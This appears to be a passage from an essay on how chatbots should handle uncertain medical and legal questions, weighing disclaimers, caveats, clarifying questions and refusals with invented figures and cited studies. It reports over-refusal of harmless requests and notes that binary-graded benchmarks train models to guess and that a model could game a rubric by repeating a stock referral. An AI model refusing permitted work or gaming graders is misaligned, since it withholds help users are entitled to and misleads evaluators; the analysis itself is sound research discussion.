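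In this example, which uses invented numbers, a user gains 10 by following an answer that is right for them and loses 50 by following one that is wrong. When the model gives a plain answer, 75% of users follow it, whether it is right or wrong for them. A blanket disclaimer lowers that to 60% in both groups. A specific caveat deters most of the users for whom the answer is wrong and few of those for whom it is right.

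| Reply | r | w | Value if q = 0.1 | Value if q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3.0 | −6.0 |
| Blanket disclaimer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.4 | −4.8 |
| Specific caveat | 0.72 | 0.30 | 4.98 | 0.54 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain answer's 3.0, for example, is 0.9 × 0.75 × 10 minus 0.1 × 0.75 × 50.

When r and w are equal, the value is r × [(1 − q)B − qH]. A blanket disclaimer that lowers both shares together moves this value towards zero, which reduces the benefit of a useful answer and the harm of a harmful one but can't make a harmful answer useful. The value is positive only when q is below B/(B + H), which is one in six here. Below that point, a plain answer is better than one with a disclaimer, and above it, refusing is better than either.

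The caveat does better because it changes the ratio of r to w. Suppose stopping the new blood-pressure tablet is safe for the 74-year-old woman unless it is a beta-blocker. Most beta-blockers have names ending in -olol, so if the chatbot adds "but not if the name on the box ends in -olol", people on beta-blockers know to wait and people on other tablets can go ahead. With the invented figures, the caveat keeps the answer worth giving until q reaches about 32%.

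Real disclaimers do not always lower both shares equally. With the same B and H and a q of 0.1, the shares that Bo and colleagues measured on LSAT questions give 3.1 without their disclaimer and 4.2 with it, while those from their jar-guessing task give 4.2 without it and 4.0 with it. So a reminder to verify can act a little like a caveat when people have some way to verify.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reaches the same threshold through test scoring. It proposes telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target t. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn none, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. If the penalty is five points, t is five sixths, which gives the same one-in-six limit on error. But nine of the ten popular tests the paper reviews grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess on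 such a test can never score worse than "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores also train models to guess.

The paper acknowledges that a penalty matching real harm is impractical, because harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. The decision model has the same weakness, because a developer will rarely know H for a particular person, but can usually tell that a mistake about a heart drug does more harm than one about a moisturizer.

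### What happens after a refusal

Refusal scores zero in the table on the assumption that a user who gets no answer does nothing. But that user may ask on a forum instead. If 40% of the forum's answers are wrong and 75% of readers follow them, the forum scores −10.5. If half of the refused users go there, refusal scores −5.25. At q = 0.3, that is better than a plain answer but worse than an answer with a disclaimer. If all of them go there, refusal is the worst of the four options.

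A refusal with a referral can also score above zero. Suppose 40% of refused users reach a clinician who is wrong 3% of the time, and all of those users follow the clinician's advice. Refusal then scores 3.28, higher than any of the answers at q = 0.3. Among people who cannot afford a clinician, the share who reach one may be close to zero. The developer could also attach the same referral to an answer.

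Safety researchers call it over-refusal when a model rejects harmless requests that look like harmful ones (*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, 2026). An earlier version of that paper, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026), tested how models respond when users claim legal authority. Four small open models refused harmless requests more often when users made this claim, so a court employee could have been more likely to be refused if she explained why she was asking.

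Models now rarely refuse medical questions outright, at least on benchmarks. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended questions to four models in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of them, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. GPT-4o's refusals were mainly in Zulu (2.0% of questions) and Swahili (1.5%), with none in English. However, models may treat a frightened patient's message as riskier than a benchmark question.

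OpenAI changed how it trains refusals in 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI had trained its older models to decide whether to refuse based on the user's request. One of them, o3, refused a blunt question about igniting a firework material from a distance but answered the same question when it was worded more technically. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to judge its own answer instead, and to choose between a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

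During reinforcement learning, each response's reward is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, both between 0 and 1. A dangerous response therefore gets no reward, no matter how helpful it is. A bare refusal also gets little because it isn't very helpful, but a refusal can still score well if it offers alternatives that serve the user's underlying goal.

To isolate the effect of this method, OpenAI trained one model with it and an otherwise identical model without it. Human reviewers who did not know which model wrote each response rated 90% of the first model's responses safe, against 87% of the second's. They found the first model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the second's in 30%.

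Those prompts concerned misuse, such as crime, hate speech and other people's private data. An honest mistake about blood pressure doesn't break a rule against misuse, so it could still get the top safety score. To use the method for professional advice, a developer would have to make the safety score reflect how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. The credit for indirect help would still apply. For example, a chatbot that won't choose someone's bankruptcy exemptions can still tell them which papers to gather and where to find legal aid.

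### Hedge the uncertain claim, not the whole answer

A hedge lets a model give a doubtful answer instead of withholding it, but it helps the user decide whether to act on that answer only if the model hedges selectively. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, yet users can't tell from its confidence which answers to doubt. For its confidence to help them do so, the model needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

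Steyvers and colleagues used the usual measure of how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It takes pairs of one right and one wrong answer and counts the share in which the right answer gets the higher confidence. According to Yona and colleagues, published results on realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a model at 0.71 that initially gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would have to discard 52% of its right ones. At 0.85, it would still discard about 28%.

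Their alternative is to match the model's wording to its internal confidence. "I'm not sure" would then mean that the model might well give a conflicting answer if asked again. This is a more modest goal than knowing the truth, and it does not catch mistakes the model makes confidently, which would reach the woman with the tablet as plain answers.

Models do not yet meet even this goal reliably. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that words such as "probably" often fail to reflect a model's internal confidence. Research cited in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* suggests that this is partly because models favour helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing doubt. Yona and colleagues point out that training models to hedge can teach them false doubt, if the training examples use "I don't know" for a fact that the model has since learned.

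*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to break a long answer into separate claims and estimate the probability that each is right. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) builds a list of hedging phrases and has AI models rate how confident each one sounds, with up to 180 ratings per phrase. A developer could use the first method to find doubtful claims and the second to word the hedges. The developer should then test the wording on people, because people in one experiment relied far more on "fairly sure" than on "pretty sure".

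*InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) describes a user who wants a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. The grading criteria deduct ten points for claiming that the tea works as well as antidepressants, and give credit for explaining that it may support mood but is not enough on its own. The model made that claim before training on such criteria, but afterward it distinguished the limited evidence from the claim about treatment. The user then learns that the tea is not a substitute for treatment, which she would not learn from the disclaimer "I am not a doctor".

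These papers show that models can learn to hedge individual claims, but they don't show that patients then make better decisions. Any improvement probably depends on whether patients have something to check, as it did in the earlier experiments on hedges.

### Name the fact that would change the answer

Doubt about a medicine can come from weak evidence or from not knowing which medicine it is. Only the second kind goes away if the user reads out the label. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, makes this distinction. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own scoring guide written by doctors. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes how a response gains or loses up to ten points on each criterion. The criteria reward hedging where the evidence is weak, asking for missing details and recognizing emergencies.

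*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) measures how often doctors disagreed about whether a response met a criterion. They disagreed in 28.0% of cases where details were missing or the wording was unclear. Where only the medicine was uncertain, they disagreed in 13.4% of cases, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. It thus seems harder to say what a good answer is when details are missing or unclear, but not when the medical question is open. The effect is real but small, since the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

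Chatbots seldom ask for the missing fact. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, analysed 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. The models they tested asked a question in fewer than 11% of those cases, and larger models were not clearly better. Models instead assume a value for the missing fact without mentioning it (*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, 2026), so the user cannot correct it.

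Training can teach a model to ask for missing details. Zhang and colleagues rewarded a model for each question that recovered hidden information, and it then asked for missing details in over 88% of vague queries without bothering people whose queries were complete. However, a simulated user answered the questions, and real patients may not know details such as the name of their tablet.

Asking too often is also a risk. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models at 135 points in medical cases, where each model had to either recommend care or ask for more information. Asking was the right choice at 37 of these points. The best model identified ten of them and the worst identified none, although the researchers had switched off or minimized the models' reasoning, which may have lowered the scores. They then asked one model separately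 whether it had enough information. It identified 36 of the 37 points where it needed more, but it also flagged 54 of the 98 where it had enough.

We can also use the decision model to work out when a question is worth asking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that learning the tablet's name cuts the chance of error to 5%. A plain answer that 75% of users follow is then worth 5.25, but if one user in five gives up rather than reply to the question, the average falls to 4.2. At an initial q of 0.3, the caveat scores only 0.54, so the chatbot should ask. At q = 0.1, the caveat scores 4.98, so the chatbot should answer at once and name the exception.

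Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, train models to make a similar choice. They tell the model the penalty for asking a question and for each word it writes. The model learns when to answer directly, cover several possible meanings or ask. They studied ambiguous requests rather than missing medical facts, but the same trade-off applies. A caveat works when there are one or two exceptions, but if a chatbot would have to list every drug interaction, it would do better to ask what other drugs the user takes.

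A clarifying question helps only if the user can answer it and the model can use the reply. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) therefore recommends asking one when the user's question has several plausible meanings, and abstaining when the model's facts keep changing across repeated attempts to answer. If the chatbot does not know whether a drug is safe for people over 70, confirming that the woman is 74 will not help it answer.

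### Say when to seek help, and repeat it when the risk rises

"See a doctor if you are worried" leaves the user to work out whether she should be worried. HealthBench is stricter in emergencies. In one example, a clinician reports that a haemophilia patient is still bleeding and losing blood pressure. A response earns ten points if it tells the clinician to call for help within the first two sentences and loses ten if it never does. The assistant that Ravichandran and colleagues tested, their own company's product, gave sensible advice on fluids but never mentioned calling anyone. It scored minus three on the criteria they list, which HealthBench counts as zero.

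Many cases are urgent only if some further fact is true. You et al. also had their five models sort 453 HealthBench conversations into emergencies, non-emergencies and these conditional cases. The models recognized between 62% and 86% of the conditional cases, and sent at most six of the 134 non-emergencies to emergency care. Under HealthBench, a response can handle a conditional case by asking for the missing fact or by setting out the conditions. Setting out the conditions gives the user something she can use even if she closes the app without replying. The dizzy woman, for example, could be told, "Call an ambulance if you faint or get chest pain. Otherwise ring the surgery today."

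*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) would give a generic "please consult a doctor" two points out of five. An answer that names the source of the uncertainty earns three, and full marks also require a next step that would reduce the uncertainty, where one is relevant. HealthBench is sometimes more lenient. When a user demands the cause of a headache and refuses to say more, one criterion awards five points for recommending professional advice. A model could learn to earn such points by repeating the same sentence every time, which would make the recommendation another routine disclaimer.

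The right warning can also change during a conversation. Suppose the woman's dizziness gets worse and the harm from a mistake rises from 50 to 200, while q stays at 0.1. The plain answer's value falls from 3.0 to −8.25, and the caveat's from 4.98 to 0.48. A warning that was adequate in the first reply is no longer enough, even though the advice is just as accurate.

Chatbots tend to recommend a lawyer or legal aid less often after the first reply. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) held three-turn conversations about legal problems with 23 models released since 2023. Between the first and second replies, 22 of the models became less likely to make such a referral, with a median fall of 12.6 percentage points. Referrals did not fall significantly further by the third reply. The drop fits Scott Winters's account of ChatGPT,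 though three turns are very different from months of use.

Some of that fall may be harmless, since people learn to ignore a referral that appears in every reply. Repeating the referral makes more sense when something changes, such as a new symptom, an approaching deadline or a step that the user can't undo. The model should also say what it has been assuming. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* points out that an assumption made early in a conversation affects every later turn and may only become visible in the final answer. When Winters could not walk across a room, a useful reply would have questioned the diagnosis as well as telling him to go to hospital.

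### Better answers and personal advice

A chatbot needs to know about the user to name the decisive fact or notice a rising risk, but using that knowledge moves its answer towards personal advice. Escher and colleagues measured this for law in an audit. They took 65 court cases about people who had helped others with legal problems, such as immigration and foreclosure, without a licence. They rewrote each case as a first-person story followed by three requests for the kind of help the court had reserved for lawyers.

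An AI classifier judged that 58.4% of the models' 26,910 responses contained legal advice rather than just information. When the user named her state, the share rose in 21 of the 23 models, by a median of 4.4 percentage points. American law differs from state to state, so a correct answer depends on knowing the user's state, but including it also made answers look more like unlicensed practice.

The researchers wrote the requests to elicit forbidden help, so the 58.4% figure does not describe ordinary use. The classifier also agreed less with the human labels than the two humans agreed with each other. One question in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* is whether a chatbot can practise law at all.

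Four lawyers each reviewed ten of the conversations and complained mainly that the chatbots had not learned enough about users' situations. When a user had been in a car accident, the chatbots did not ask about neurological injuries, even though clients tend to mention only broken bones. When asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, they suggested bankruptcy without finding out whether the homeowner could afford to keep the house or would do better to sell it. But the immigration lawyer objected when a chatbot asked about arrests and overstayed visas, because attorney-client confidentiality would not protect the user's answers.

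Tailoring an answer to the user's circumstances can make it correct. A tenant who asks when her response is due needs a date, which may depend on how she received the papers. In Australia and the EU, a developer whose chatbot collects someone's circumstances and then gives a stock answer may still take on the legal risk of personal advice, without the accuracy of a tailored answer.

One reason to stay general is that people may trust tailored advice more. In the AI Security Institute's trial, personal information made people slightly more likely to report following the advice. If the advice is no more accurate, this helps when q is low and does harm when q is high. With that trial's figures for r and w, a plain answer's score at q = 0.3 would fall from −5.9 to −6.2. A few good questions may also convince a user that the chatbot has examined her whole case. A lawyer who missed something could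 face a malpractice claim or lose her licence, but neither remedy fits a chatbot. Escher and colleagues cite evidence that litigants who draft court papers with AI get worse results, though people with weaker cases may be more likely to use AI this way.

On balance, the argument for tailoring is stronger when one missing fact could reverse the answer, because a general answer will then be wrong for a predictable group of people, and weaker when the facts are sensitive and would change the answer little. A chatbot can respect both concerns by asking only for facts the answer depends on. An immigrant who asks which form to file may have to say how she entered the country, but she should not have to list her arrests unless they affect the choice. Before asking, the chatbot should warn her that the conversation is not confidential.

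### Conditional answers, licensed review and a safe harbour

A model can reduce the conflict by giving the rule with its branches and letting the user apply it. The chatbot could explain how to calculate the tenant's deadline if someone handed her the papers and if they came by post. This is closer to a published guide than to advice on her case, and she doesn't have to reveal which branch applies. It works for two branches but not for twenty, and she may still choose the wrong one.

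Another option is licensed review, in which the chatbot collects the facts and drafts an answer, and a lawyer or clinician approves it before the user sees it. The professional would be accountable and could ask about anything the chatbot missed. But review takes time and money, and legal aid organizations already turn away half of the problems people bring them. A developer could reserve review for cases where a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, such as an immigration filing. The reviewer would also need enough time to question the draft, because professionals over-rely on automated suggestions too.

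A legal safe harbour would protect developers from a charge of unlicensed practice if they met certain conditions. Escher and colleagues describe proposals to exempt legal chatbots that pass certification or vetting, and a more radical view that states should not enforce unlicensed-practice rules against software at all. They are sceptical of both. They want regulators to use the existing law, and say that any exemption should rest on evidence about what chatbots do for users. They still think AI advice could be useful in some areas, such as clearing criminal records, where the user's goal and the procedure are both straightforward.

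Texas has a safe harbour for legal software, but sellers qualify by displaying a disclaimer. It would be better to make them pass tests of how the software behaves. A regulator could require a chatbot to ask for the decisive fact in most cases where it is missing, give correct deadlines, and refer users elsewhere when it handles their kind of problem badly. The regulator would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer changed the model, and keep some questions secret so that developers could not train on them. It should also not rely only on tests written by the companies it regulates. *MDIA* (2026) raises this conflict of interest about medical benchmarks like OpenAI's.

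The protection could cover only licensing violations and leave negligence claims in place. A developer could then tell the tenant her deadline without violating licensing law, and she could still sue if it carelessly gave her the wrong date. Some developers would find that too little protection and go on refusing. Full immunity would persuade more of them to answer, but a tenant who lost her home because of the answer would bear the whole loss.
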